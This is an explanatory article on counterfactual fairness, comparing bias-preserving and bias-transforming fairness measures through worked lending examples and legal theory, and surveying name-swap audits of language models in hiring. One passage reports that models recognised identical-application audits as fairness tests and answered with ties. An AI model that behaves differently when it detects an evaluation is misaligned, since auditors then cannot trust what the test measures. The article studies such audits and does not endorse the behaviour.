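# Bias-preserving counterfactual fairness: whether a fair counterfactual can keep the existing social structure intact

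## Counterfactual fairness and the causal model behind it

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or admit a student. A decision meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, for example if a woman had been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for predictions that computers learn from past records, because those records may reflect discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri still called it the leading causal definition of fairness in machine learning in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025).

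Nobody can observe how a woman would have fared as a man, so researchers must estimate this with a model of how group membership affects schooling, pay, place of residence and anything else relevant to the decision. They build that model from society as it exists, including its pay gaps.

### Protected attributes and causal models

A protected attribute, written A in formulas, is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) point to the lists in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and Article 3 of the German constitution. Counterfactual fairness offers no method for choosing the attribute. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, calls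 the choice a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value from its causes. Some of those causes are recorded in the data. The rest, which might include talent, luck or health, are background factors, written U, and nothing else in the model affects them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same four researchers, suggests thinking of U as a description of one particular person at one point in time.

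Take a lender that decides on loans by salary. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let X be annual salary in thousands. Suppose that salaries follow this equation:

X = 50 − 12A + U

The numbers are invented. If U averages zero in both groups, the average man earns 50,000 and the average woman 38,000, so being a woman lowers annual income by 12,000. The lender approves anyone with X of 46 or more.

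A causal graph shows the same model as arrows from causes to effects. Here, arrows run from A to X, from U to X, and from X to the lender's decision. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached by following the arrows from A. Salary (X) and the decision are descendants of A, but U is not.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 differs from looking up men in the lender's files, because those men are different people with different background factors. For example, if a man and a woman both earn 46,000, his U is −4 and hers is 8.

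### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues take their three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a woman who earns 40,000 applies for a loan and the lender refuses her.

1. Infer the background factors (Pearl's term is abduction). Her salary and sex give 40 = 50 − 12 + U, so U = 2. She earns 2,000 more than the average woman.
2. Set the attribute (action). A changes from 1 to 0. Her U stays at 2, and the salary equation stays as it was.
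3. Recompute everything downstream (prediction). Her salary becomes 50 − 0 + 2 = 52, which is above 46, so the lender approves.

She gets a refusal in the observed world and a loan in the counterfactual world. The lender's rule is therefore not counterfactually fair.

The rule works against only some women in this way. A man gets a loan if his U is at least −4, while a woman needs a U of at least 8. Only people whose U lies between those two values would get a different decision if their sex were different. These are women who earn from 34,000 up to 46,000 and men who earn from 46,000 up to 58,000. A woman who earns 30,000 would earn 42,000 as a man, and the lender would refuse her either way.

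Published examples have the same form. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 whose loan application a bank rejects. In their model, her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The computation can also start from a member of the advantaged group. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) imagine a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, an example based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Income runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob, a local with an income of 0.9, has a U of 0.2 and would have an income of 0.7 as an immigrant. The authority's model is fair to him if it would rate that immigrant as no more likely to commit fraud than Bob.

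### The definition

Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as whether a borrower repays, and let Ŷ be the prediction or decision. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if a person's chance of each possible prediction stays the same when A takes a different value and the effects of that change run through the model. In the notation of Loftus and colleagues:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

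This has to hold for every prediction y, every kind of person (x, a) and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction for someone with background factors U when A is a. Both sides have the same evidence about the actual person after the vertical bar, here that she is a woman who earns 40,000. They differ only in the value of A inside Ŷ.

In the salary example, the evidence determines U exactly, so each probability is either 0 or 1. In richer models, the evidence only narrows U down, and the two distributions of predictions must match.

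The definition applies to each person individually, which makes it stricter than a comparison of averages. Loftus and colleagues give a case that comparing averages would miss. Suppose half of all people have a background factor of 1 and half have 0. Among those with a 1, women get a positive decision and men a negative one; among those with a 0, it is the other way round. If everyone were a woman, or everyone a man, half would still get a positive decision, but each person would have received the opposite decision if they had been the other sex.

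A lender can meet the definition by looking only at U. If it approves anyone whose U is at least −4, the woman with a U of 2 gets a loan, and so does her male counterpart, because changing A does not change U. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove in a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. An intervention on A can alter only A and its descendants, so every other variable keeps its distribution, as does anything computed from those variables.

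| Applicant | Salary | U | Salary as the other sex | Approve if salary ≥ 46 | Approve if U ≥ −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40 | 2 | 52 | No; yes as a man | Yes in both worlds |
| Man | 52 | 2 | 40 | Yes; no as a woman | Yes in both worlds |
| Woman | 30 | −8 | 42 | No in both worlds | No in both worlds |

Any other cut-off on U would also satisfy the definition. Tossing a coin would too, as Silva points out, though the lender would lose money. Counterfactual fairness restricts the information a prediction may use, but the lender still has to decide how to use the permitted information well.

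### Deleting the attribute from the inputs

A simpler approach, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, is to leave the protected attribute out of the decision. The lender in the example already does this, since its rule uses salary and not sex. The woman earning 40,000 is still refused the loan because of the 12,000 penalty, since her sex affects her salary and the rule depends on her salary.

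The lender needs to know the attribute A to apply the rule based on U, because U does not appear on any application form and has to be calculated as U = X − 50 + 12A. In terms of salary, the rule approves men from 46,000 and women from 34,000. It also shows that the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A formula may include salary, a descendant of A, provided that the effect of A cancels out, as it does here through the term 12A. Silva regards counterfactual fairness and unawareness as opposites because counterfactual fairness tries to remove the attribute's effect on the other variables, while unawareness leaves all of it in.

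Kusner and colleagues show with a car insurer how deletion can create unfairness where there was none. Aggressive drivers (U) have more accidents (Y) and tend to prefer red cars (X). People of a certain race (A) also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. With the linear equations X = αA + βU and Y = γU, an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone charges people of that race more. If it fits an ordinary regression to both colour and race, the result is

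Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The race term cancels the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and only aggressiveness remains.

Adding A to the inputs does not always make a prediction fair, however. The insurer's regression is fair because race has no effect on accidents. In the lending example, sex affects salary, which presumably affects whether people can repay. If repayment depends on salary alone, a regression on salary and sex gives sex no weight, and the lender still judges by salary. Loftus and colleagues discuss this chain, from A to X to Y, and conclude that the prediction may use X only through its background factor.

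### Where the equations come from

The salary example starts from a known equation, which real lenders do not have. The least demanding approach is to use only recorded variables that A does not affect. This requires assumptions about what causes what, but no equations. When A is race or sex, few recorded variables are unaffected by it.

Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex affected the students' entrance exam scores and earlier grades, so no recorded variable was safe to use. They tried two substitutes. In one, they assumed that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, influences all the scores, and estimated it. In the other, they predicted exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex and kept the remainders, the part of each score that race and sex did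 not account for. The U in the salary example is such a remainder.

Both versions lose some accuracy. The typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.918 with the remainders and 0.929 with estimated knowledge, compared with 0.894 for a predictor that only left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. To test for fairness, the researchers generated data from their own fitted model. This is a reasonable way to see how the method behaves when the model is correct, but it doesn't show that the model is correct.

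Such evidence is hard to find. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Silva shows the problem in an equation like the one for salary, which has a single U that stays the same for each person in both worlds. The model could instead give everybody two background factors, one for their salary as a woman and one for their salary as a man, and the lender's records would look the same. If the two factors are unrelated, knowing that a woman earns 40,000 doesn't help predict what she would earn as a man, and the best guess is the male average of 50,000 instead of 52,000.

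The arrows in the causal graph can also be wrong. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 causal graphs and that practitioners are rarely sure which is right. They propose repeating the fairness check over many plausible graphs and reporting how much the answer varies. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no true model to find. They treat the model as a view of the discrimination problem that the people involved have agreed on, and accept that other views may be just as defensible.

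### The penalty in the counterfactual world

Suppose, though, that everyone agrees on the equation and that it is right. Only the second of the three steps changes a variable directly, and it changes A for one applicant. The equation X = 50 − 12A + U also holds in the counterfactual world. The applicant earns 52,000 in that world because she is a man there, but any woman there still earns 12,000 less than a man with the same background factors.

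Proponents of counterfactual fairness acknowledge that a fair prediction can leave the existing social structure intact. Loftus and colleagues write that ideally no causal path would lead from the protected attribute A to the outcome Y. They call cutting the link between A and the prediction "only one aspect of the problem", and they make no formal claim that fair predictions will cause the other links to disappear. Kusner and colleagues concede that a bank can lend fairly to women who own businesses while customers go on avoiding those businesses. Silva considers a business owner who will face prejudice over his ethnic background where he plans to trade. A counterfactually fair prediction takes into account how he would do with a different background, but it does not lower his risk of default, and Silva asks whether the loan helps him.

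Bothmann and colleagues instead imagine a world in which protected attributes have no causal effects. The salary equation there would have no −12A term for anyone, whereas counterfactual fairness keeps the term. *Privilege Scores* (2025) nevertheless counts counterfactual fairness among the "bias-transforming" methods, a label from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors for methods that aim to change an unjust status quo. The lender in the example would treat the applicant better than before, but it would do so by comparing her with a man in a world where women are still paid 12,000 less, and it is not obvious in what sense that world is fair.

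## What makes a fairness measure bias-preserving

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) introduced the terms "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* to compare fairness measures with the aims of European Union (EU) non-discrimination law. Their test uses an imaginary classifier (a program that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse") that reproduces every recorded outcome. A measure is bias-preserving if this classifier always satisfies it and bias-transforming if the classifier can fail it.

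Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell classify counterfactual fairness as bias-transforming. Russell is one of the four researchers who proposed it. The label depends only on how a measure relates to past outcomes, not on what the imagined world looks like, so it can apply even to a method that imagines a world with the pay gap still in place.

### Formal and substantive equality

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, which *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) summarises as an apparently neutral requirement that puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. A minimum height for a job, for example, applies to everyone but excludes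 more women than men. A fire service may still be able to justify physical requirements on safety grounds.

Wachter and colleagues connect direct discrimination with formal equality, the principle of treating like cases alike, and indirect discrimination with substantive equality, which takes account of people's unequal starting positions. They quote a 1965 speech in which US President Lyndon Johnson argued that bringing a man who has spent years in chains to the starting line and telling him to compete does not make the race fair. The lender in the salary example provides formal equality because it applies the same threshold of 46,000 to everyone. Substantive equality would also require it to consider why women earn 12,000 less.

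Substantive equality of opportunity in this sense concerns the selection procedure and its criteria, and does not require equal results. An employer might, for instance, give less weight to recommendation letters if their writers tend to describe men and women differently. Wachter and colleagues distinguish this from positive action, which can leave the procedure as it is and adjust who gets the posts, for example by reserving half of the police posts in Northern Ireland for Catholics and half for Protestants.

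Wachter and colleagues cite European Court of Justice rulings and many legal scholars to argue that EU law aims at substantive equality. It is less clear what this aim obliges anyone to do. They acknowledge that courts have formulated specific active duties in only a few narrow areas, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled people, and they cite the legal scholar Marc De Vos, who criticises both the legislator and the Court for failing to define the goals clearly. The law also does not prescribe a formula. Some of the courts' tests for indirect discrimination match demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, but the courts do not expect exact parity. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) adds that EU law does not require developers to enforce fairness across all of a model's possible outputs.

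### The error-free classifier test

Wachter and colleagues define social bias as any systematic preference for making positive decisions for one group over another. Under this neutral definition, a bias need not be wrong. They contrast it with technical bias, which arises when a model is less accurate for some groups than for others and so adds inequality that was not in the data.

Their main example is from England. The pandemic prevented school-leaving exams in 2020, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict grades. The algorithm fitted grades to each school's past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower marks than they deserved. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions. This corrected the technical bias but left in place the unequal schooling behind the past results. Even a perfect forecast of every pupil's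 exam mark would have reproduced the effects of that schooling.

To detect this kind of reproduction, the test replaces the prediction Ŷ with the recorded outcome Y in a fairness measure's formula and checks whether the formula then holds for every possible dataset. This substitution represents an error-free classifier. Wachter and colleagues chose that case because developers usually want the most accurate system that satisfies their fairness measure, and a perfect one is the ideal.

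Suppose the lender has past records for 100 women and 100 men, and U is spread evenly from −20 to 20 in each group. The lender's effective cut-offs were −4 for men and 8 for women, so it approved 60 men and 30 women. A new classifier learns from these records and reproduces all 200 decisions.

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same recorded outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = i, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = i, A = a′), for i = 0 and i = 1

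Replacing Ŷ with Y turns each side into the probability that Y is 1 given Y. This is 1 for people the lender approved and 0 for people it refused, whatever their sex. The classifier approves all 30 women and 60 men who got loans and none of the 70 women and 40 men who did not. Equalized odds is bias-preserving because a classifier that reproduces the lender's decisions satisfies it whatever those decisions were.

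Demographic parity does not mention the recorded outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

After the replacement, demographic parity becomes P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a′), which is true only if the lender approved men and women at the same rate in the past. It approved 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so the error-free classifier fails and demographic parity is bias-transforming. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports a related result for classifiers in general, that enforcing both demographic parity and equalized odds requires either groups with equal rates of positive recorded outcomes or a classifier that decides at random.

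Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 measures from a 2018 survey by Verma and Rubin and counted 13 as bias-preserving. An error-free classifier satisfies 11 of these on any dataset. The 11 measures balance different types of error between groups, and an error-free classifier makes no errors in any group.

The other two measures, fairness through unawareness and causal discrimination, are conditional. Causal discrimination compares two people whose inputs differ only in the protected attribute. An error-free classifier passes both measures if it can predict perfectly without using that attribute. In the lending example it can, because past decisions depended only on salary. If loan officers had openly set a higher salary threshold for women, a classifier given only salaries could not have reproduced their decisions.

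The remaining seven measures are bias-transforming. They include demographic parity, a conditional version of it, and several causal measures, among them counterfactual fairness.

### Counterfactual fairness under the test

Replacing Ŷ with Y in the definition of counterfactual fairness gives:

P(Y(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This means that each person would have had the same chance of the recorded outcome if they had belonged to the other group. It is false whenever the protected attribute affects that chance for anyone. Among the lender's past applicants, 30 women and 30 men had a U between −4 and 8, so they would have received the opposite decision if they had been the other sex. A classifier that copies these decisions is therefore not counterfactually fair.

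| Measure | What has to be equal | Result for the error-free classifier | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among people with the same recorded outcome | 100% and 0% for both sexes | Bias-preserving |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates of the groups | 30% of women, 60% of men | Bias-transforming |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each person's decision in the observed and counterfactual worlds | Different for 30 women and 30 men | Bias-transforming |

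The error-free classifier would pass if the attribute had no effect on the outcome, as with race and accidents in the car insurer example. The measure is still bias-transforming, because a measure counts as bias-transforming if an error-free classifier can fail it.

By contrast, the rule that approves anyone with a U of at least −4 is counterfactually fair but violates equalized odds. It approves 60 women and 60 men, including 30 of the 70 women whom the lender had refused (43%) but none of the 40 refused men. An auditor who relied on equalized odds would count those 30 loans as errors.

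Wachter and colleagues write that causal methods such as counterfactual fairness model societal bias "in order to eliminate" it. The test supports only the conclusion that a counterfactually fair lender cannot always copy its past decisions. The result would be the same if the salary penalty for women were 2,000 instead of 12,000, since gender would still change some decisions. It would also be the same whether or not other women in the counterfactual world still earned less than comparable men, because the test doesn't depend on how that world is built.

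"Preserving" therefore has two meanings. A fairness measure is bias-preserving if exact copies of past outcomes always satisfy it. A counterfactual is structure-preserving if it changes a person's group but keeps the causal relations of the observed world. Counterfactual fairness is a bias-transforming measure that uses a structure-preserving counterfactual.

A bias-transforming measure can also leave a particular inequality untouched. Conditional demographic parity requires equal approval rates among people who share some further characteristic, which the developer chooses. If the lender chooses salary, its old rule passes because it approves every applicant who earns 46,000 or more, regardless of sex, and nobody who earns less. Yet women still get half as many loans as men. Wachter and colleagues recognise that developers may choose convenient characteristics, and want them to publish the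 choice with summary statistics so that regulators and the people affected can dispute it.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the main advantage of bias-transforming measures is that they require somebody to decide openly which biases should remain. This is a good description of conditional demographic parity and of causal methods that let a developer keep chosen causal paths. It fits ordinary counterfactual fairness less well, because that measure excludes every effect of the attribute on the prediction. The developer's choices are mostly in the causal model, and a reader of the final decisions may never see them.

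### The argument that the status quo is not neutral

Wachter and colleagues argue that copying past outcomes is neutral only if the past decisions were acceptable, even though copying them requires no new decision about who deserves more. They cite a wide range of evidence that many were not. In one US experiment, university scientists assessed identical applications for a laboratory post under either a man's or a woman's name. They rated the applicants with a woman's name as less competent and offered them lower starting salaries. Wachter and colleagues also cite a pay gap between men and women in the UK of 18% to 23% in 2016, depending on the sector.

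The experiment is stronger evidence of injustice than the pay gap because it changed only the name, so it shows unequal treatment directly. The pay gap shows that the groups' positions differ, but we can't tell from the figure alone how much of the difference is unjust. Both kinds of inequality can end up in the records a classifier learns from, and equalized odds treats them alike.

Wachter and colleagues draw a legal conclusion from this. If a company uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions in a field with known and unjustified inequality, they argue, a claimant could cite the historical disparity as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, because an accurate model will often reproduce it. The company would then have to show that its method served a legitimate aim and was necessary and proportionate. Necessity would be difficult to prove if a bias-transforming measure could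 achieve the same aim with less harm. This is a prediction about a hypothetical case. They do not claim that bias-preserving measures are illegal, and they accept them for testing a system, for outcomes that can be known exactly, such as the result of a biopsy, and for disparities that a court has already found justified.

The argument has an earlier form in US constitutional law. In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein (1993) criticises judges for treating existing conditions as neutral and just, and any departure from them as partisan. He calls this "status quo neutrality" and applies the term to existing distributions of property, income, legal rights and preferences.

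Sunstein had developed the idea in a 1987 article about the *Lochner* era, when the US Supreme Court struck down minimum wage laws and limits on working hours. According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the justices' main error was to treat the market under the common law as natural. They used it as the baseline for judging new laws, although it too was created by law. Bernstein re-examined this account, and in *Reply Lochnering* (2003) Sunstein conceded that his article was not a work of legal history but maintained that the Court had used common-law baselines to question legislation.

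Sunstein would let a government keep an existing arrangement if it can give public reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues similarly accept disparities that the decision-maker can justify. It is hard to say what counts as a good enough reason, and Bennett, in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* (1994), a review of Sunstein's book, complains that Sunstein never settles this. Bennett also finds that Sunstein himself relies on the status quo. Sunstein defends private property because it protects people's expectations and their independence from the state, and he would regulate broadcasters much more than newspapers, as US law already did.

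Existing conditions still need a justification, but Bennett's objection shows that rejecting one baseline does not supply another. A lender that no longer trusts its past decisions could adopt demographic parity, conditional demographic parity or counterfactual fairness. All three are bias-transforming, yet the lender's old rule satisfies conditional demographic parity when it conditions on salary and fails the other two.

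### Whether a decision should correct an unjust difference

The recommendation to use bias-transforming measures also depends on a moral premise. Wachter and colleagues explicitly assume that readers find at least some existing inequality wrong. They add that anyone who rejects this assumption can also reject the claim that preserving the inequality is a problem. Such a reader could still accept the error-free classifier test, because it is mathematical.

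Recent papers use the classification but disagree about which category to prefer. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search and retrieval, deliberately takes a bias-preserving approach, aiming to represent individuals as they are in the real world and to stop search engines from adding further gender bias. *Privilege Scores* favours bias-transforming methods when the status quo is non-neutral, meaning that it already reflects unjust advantage, but calls for a more explicit statement of what those methods measure and correct.

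The same disagreement appears in work that does not depend on the two labels. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on hiring software, describes a feature of equalized odds: it does not penalise a classifier for "legitimate correlation" between the protected attribute and the outcome. The formula cannot determine whether a correlation is legitimate. In the lender's records, sex correlates with approval because of the pay gap, and equalized odds accepts that correlation whatever caused it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that accuracy alone cannot justify a system when accurate classification conflicts with expanding what people can do.

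Agreeing that a difference is unjust does not mean that each decision should offset it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a bank that blindly enforces demographic parity may lend to people who earn too little to repay. More members of the disadvantaged group could then go bankrupt, which would increase inequality. The warning also applies to counterfactual fairness, because the 30 additional women who get loans under the rule based on U still earn between 34,000 and 46,000.

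In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) distinguish between people's innate potential, the abilities they later develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees. They call the influences that turn equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias", some of which may be just. On one view, the inequality that results when parents read bedtime stories to their children is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures. Luck egalitarians would disagree, because they regard inequalities as unjust when people are not responsible for them. Whether a gap needs correcting therefore depends partly on which theory of justice one accepts.

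They test the principle that demographic parity is required if, and only if, groups have equal innate potential and either injustice or faulty measurement has since made them appear different. For simplicity, they assume the measurements are accurate, then give a counterexample to each half of the principle.

One counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. Most members of an "orange" group live in the city and most members of a "green" group live in the suburbs, because each group has a mild, innate preference for living near its own members. A drone saves more people where the population is dense, so a system that maximises rescues gives orange residents perhaps ten times the green residents' chance of survival. No injustice produced the housing pattern, yet Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for more equal chances. They admit that this example is the less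 robust of the two, because someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will reject it. They would themselves only move towards parity, balancing it against the number of lives saved.

Their stronger example involves a severe congenital disorder. Discrimination has forced many green mothers to live near polluting factories, so more of their children will develop the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents it but causes regular migraines. Suppose a test predicts perfectly which children will be ill. Doctors who follow it will treat more green patients, which violates demographic parity, and the difference results from a clear injustice. Still, nobody has reason to complain, because everyone who needs the treatment gets it and everyone else avoids the migraines. Any move towards parity would mean at least one wrong diagnosis.

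The example is unusual because the treatment harms people who do not need it, whereas most rejected applicants want the loan or the job. Hertweck and colleagues answer that university places and parole can harm some recipients too. The case also resembles the exception that Wachter and colleagues make for outcomes known exactly, so it weakens their recommendation less than it weakens the general principle. But it is a problem for anyone who would require counterfactual fairness everywhere. Some green children will be ill only because of where discrimination forced their mothers to live, and would have been healthy as members of the orange group. A counterfactually fair test would have to give the same prediction to a green and an orange child with the same background factors, even when only the green child will be ill.

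## Comparing people with all else equal, or with the effects of group membership adjusted

In a discrimination case, deciding which differences to correct means deciding whom to compare. The complainant is the person who alleges discrimination. The comparator is a real or constructed person from another group whose treatment shows whether the complainant has a case. In the salary example, the case of the woman who earns 40,000 depends on whether she is compared with a man who has the same salary, whom the lender would also refuse, or with a man who earns 52,000, whom it would approve.

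*Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. An all-else-equal comparison (*ceteris paribus*) changes only the protected attribute. An adjusted comparison (*mutatis mutandis*) also changes whatever the attribute has influenced. Counterfactual fairness relies on adjusted comparisons, while most established tests for discrimination hold everything else equal.

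### Clara, Mike and Vincent

In one example, a university grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It refuses tenure to Clara, who has published 12 papers, and she alleges discrimination. If she is compared with Mike, who also has 12 papers and was also refused, she has no case. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers has found that parenthood holds women back more than men. If she has published six fewer papers because of motherhood, a better comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and recently received tenure, and she does have a case when compared with him.

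Let x stand for the attributes that the decision may use, here the number of papers, and a for the protected attribute. A distance d measures how much two people differ in x. Person j is an all-else-equal comparator for complainant i if

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε and aᵢ ≠ aⱼ

where ε is the largest difference that the tester will tolerate. Clara and Mike have a distance of 0. For the adjusted comparison, a model g first estimates what the complainant's attributes would have been in the other group, and the tester then looks for someone close to that estimate:

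d(g(xᵢ, aᵢ), xⱼ) ≤ ε and aᵢ ≠ aⱼ

Here g turns Clara's 12 papers into 18, so the distance to Vincent is 0 and the distance to Mike is 6. The three-step method for computing counterfactuals can serve as g, as can other models that generate data. If the protected attribute has no effect on x, g changes nothing and both definitions select the same people.

In the salary example, the woman and the man who earns 52,000 both have a U of 2, while the man who earns 40,000 has a U of −10. An all-else-equal comparison therefore matches people on salary, and an adjusted comparison matches them on background factors.

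Any rule that ignores the protected attribute, like the lender's, passes an exact all-else-equal test, however large the pay gap. The university also passes, because it would refuse anyone with 12 papers.

### What each comparison leaves in place

A court that compares Clara with Mike accepts her 12 papers as the right starting point. It disregards any effect motherhood had on her career because that effect came before the university's decision. Sunstein's criticism of judges who treat existing distributions as neutral applies to this choice. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann also objects to it, arguing that race and sex shape most of the other attributes the comparison holds equal.

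A comparison with Vincent corrects Clara's publication record by placing her in the position men have now, but it does not change that position or the university's practice of counting only papers. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe Vincent as representing a Clara who had never faced the expectation of being the main caregiver. His 18 papers become the standard, although he may have had time to write them because someone else looked after his children. In a society where parents shared childcare equally, fathers might publish less, and the right comparator might have 15 papers instead of 18.

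Alvarez and Ruggieri say they do not consider the all-else-equal comparator wrong or the adjusted one better. One reason is that the law's basic principle, to treat similar people similarly, leaves open who counts as similar. They take this point from the legal scholar Peter Westen, who argued that equality is a circular idea. Somebody has to choose the distance d, and that choice requires judging which differences should count. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that nobody can present a discrimination test as unbiased.

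The right comparison may also depend on the decision. All-else-equal tests suit direct discrimination, where the decision-maker reacts to the attribute itself. When US orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen, the judges could still hear everything they needed, and how well someone plays should not depend on sex. Removing the name from a CV is less effective because the employer can still see the applicant's school and hobbies, which may be related to race or sex but may also be evidence of ability. Alvarez and Ruggieri think an adjusted comparison might work better for CVs.

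Alvarez and Ruggieri are not entirely neutral, however. In their work on testing methods, they call the adjusted comparison clearly preferable for anyone who regards the protected attribute as a social construct. They also say it serves substantive equality, citing Wachter and colleagues, but they mix up the labels. They give demographic parity as an example of a bias-preserving measure and equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds, as a bias-transforming one. The error-free classifier test gives the opposite result for both.

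### Tests that change only a name

Researchers now run thousands of all-else-equal tests on language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models act as hiring managers for 6,006 real US job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to call each candidate, producing 24,024 pairs of answers per model.

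GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models.

Since the two profiles are otherwise identical, a gap is good evidence that the model's output is affected by the name, or by something the name suggests, such as social class. But a model with no gap has only passed the same test as the lender. The audit gives both candidates the same education and work history, so it can't show how the model treats differences in either between real groups.

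Using identical applications can also make the purpose of a test obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank four copies of one application under names that suggested different races. The models declared a tie every time, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, where the purpose was less obvious. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a difference that remained significant after correction.

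The meaning of "all else" is not always clear. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed the names, titles and pronouns on 2,484 résumés and added descriptions that people more often use for men ("decisive") or for women ("empathetic"). Five models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated a suitable salary. In all ten cases, the average was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the parts separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An audit that kept the descriptions the same would have missed their share of the gap.

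In economics, *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) similarly separates the direct effect of a person's group on a decision from systemic discrimination, which comes from other decisions. In one of its field experiments, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, who then had fewer chances to gain the experience that later employers rewarded. An audit that gives both candidates the same experience excludes this effect. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) makes a related criticism of audits that insert names into résumés, because doing so can break the usual links between group membership and other attributes. To keep those links, it uses 60,800 résumés generated from US population statistics.

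### Counterfactual situation testing

Situation testing began as a legal tool. Investigators send out actors with matching backgrounds who differ in the protected attribute, and check whether they are treated the same. A later version searches records of past decisions for similar people instead. Alvarez and Ruggieri adapted this version to the adjusted comparison and called the result counterfactual situation testing. They describe its principle as "fairness given the difference", a phrase Kohler-Hausmann had used in a 2021 panel discussion.

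The method needs a set of decisions, the program that made them and a causal model. The following example applies it to a woman's complaint about a bank.

1. Compute her counterfactual. In the loan example from Alvarez and Ruggieri, this raises the woman's salary from 35,000 to 50,796 and her balance from 7,048 to 13,852.
2. Find the k women whose salaries and balances are closest to hers. They form the control group.
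3. Find the k men whose salaries and balances are closest to those of her counterfactual. They form the test group.
4. Subtract the refusal rate in the test group from the refusal rate in the control group: Δp = p_c − p_t.
5. Calculate how far chance might explain the difference.

Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where it looks for men close to the woman herself. Both methods measure the distance between two people by averaging their differences across all attributes. They divide the difference in a numerical attribute by that attribute's range in the data. For a categorical attribute, such as occupation, the difference is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they do not.

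A woman is a potential case of discrimination if Δp is above zero, or above some other tolerance that a court might set. For the fifth step, Alvarez and Ruggieri compute the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

Δp − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

If this is also above zero, they call the case statistically significant.

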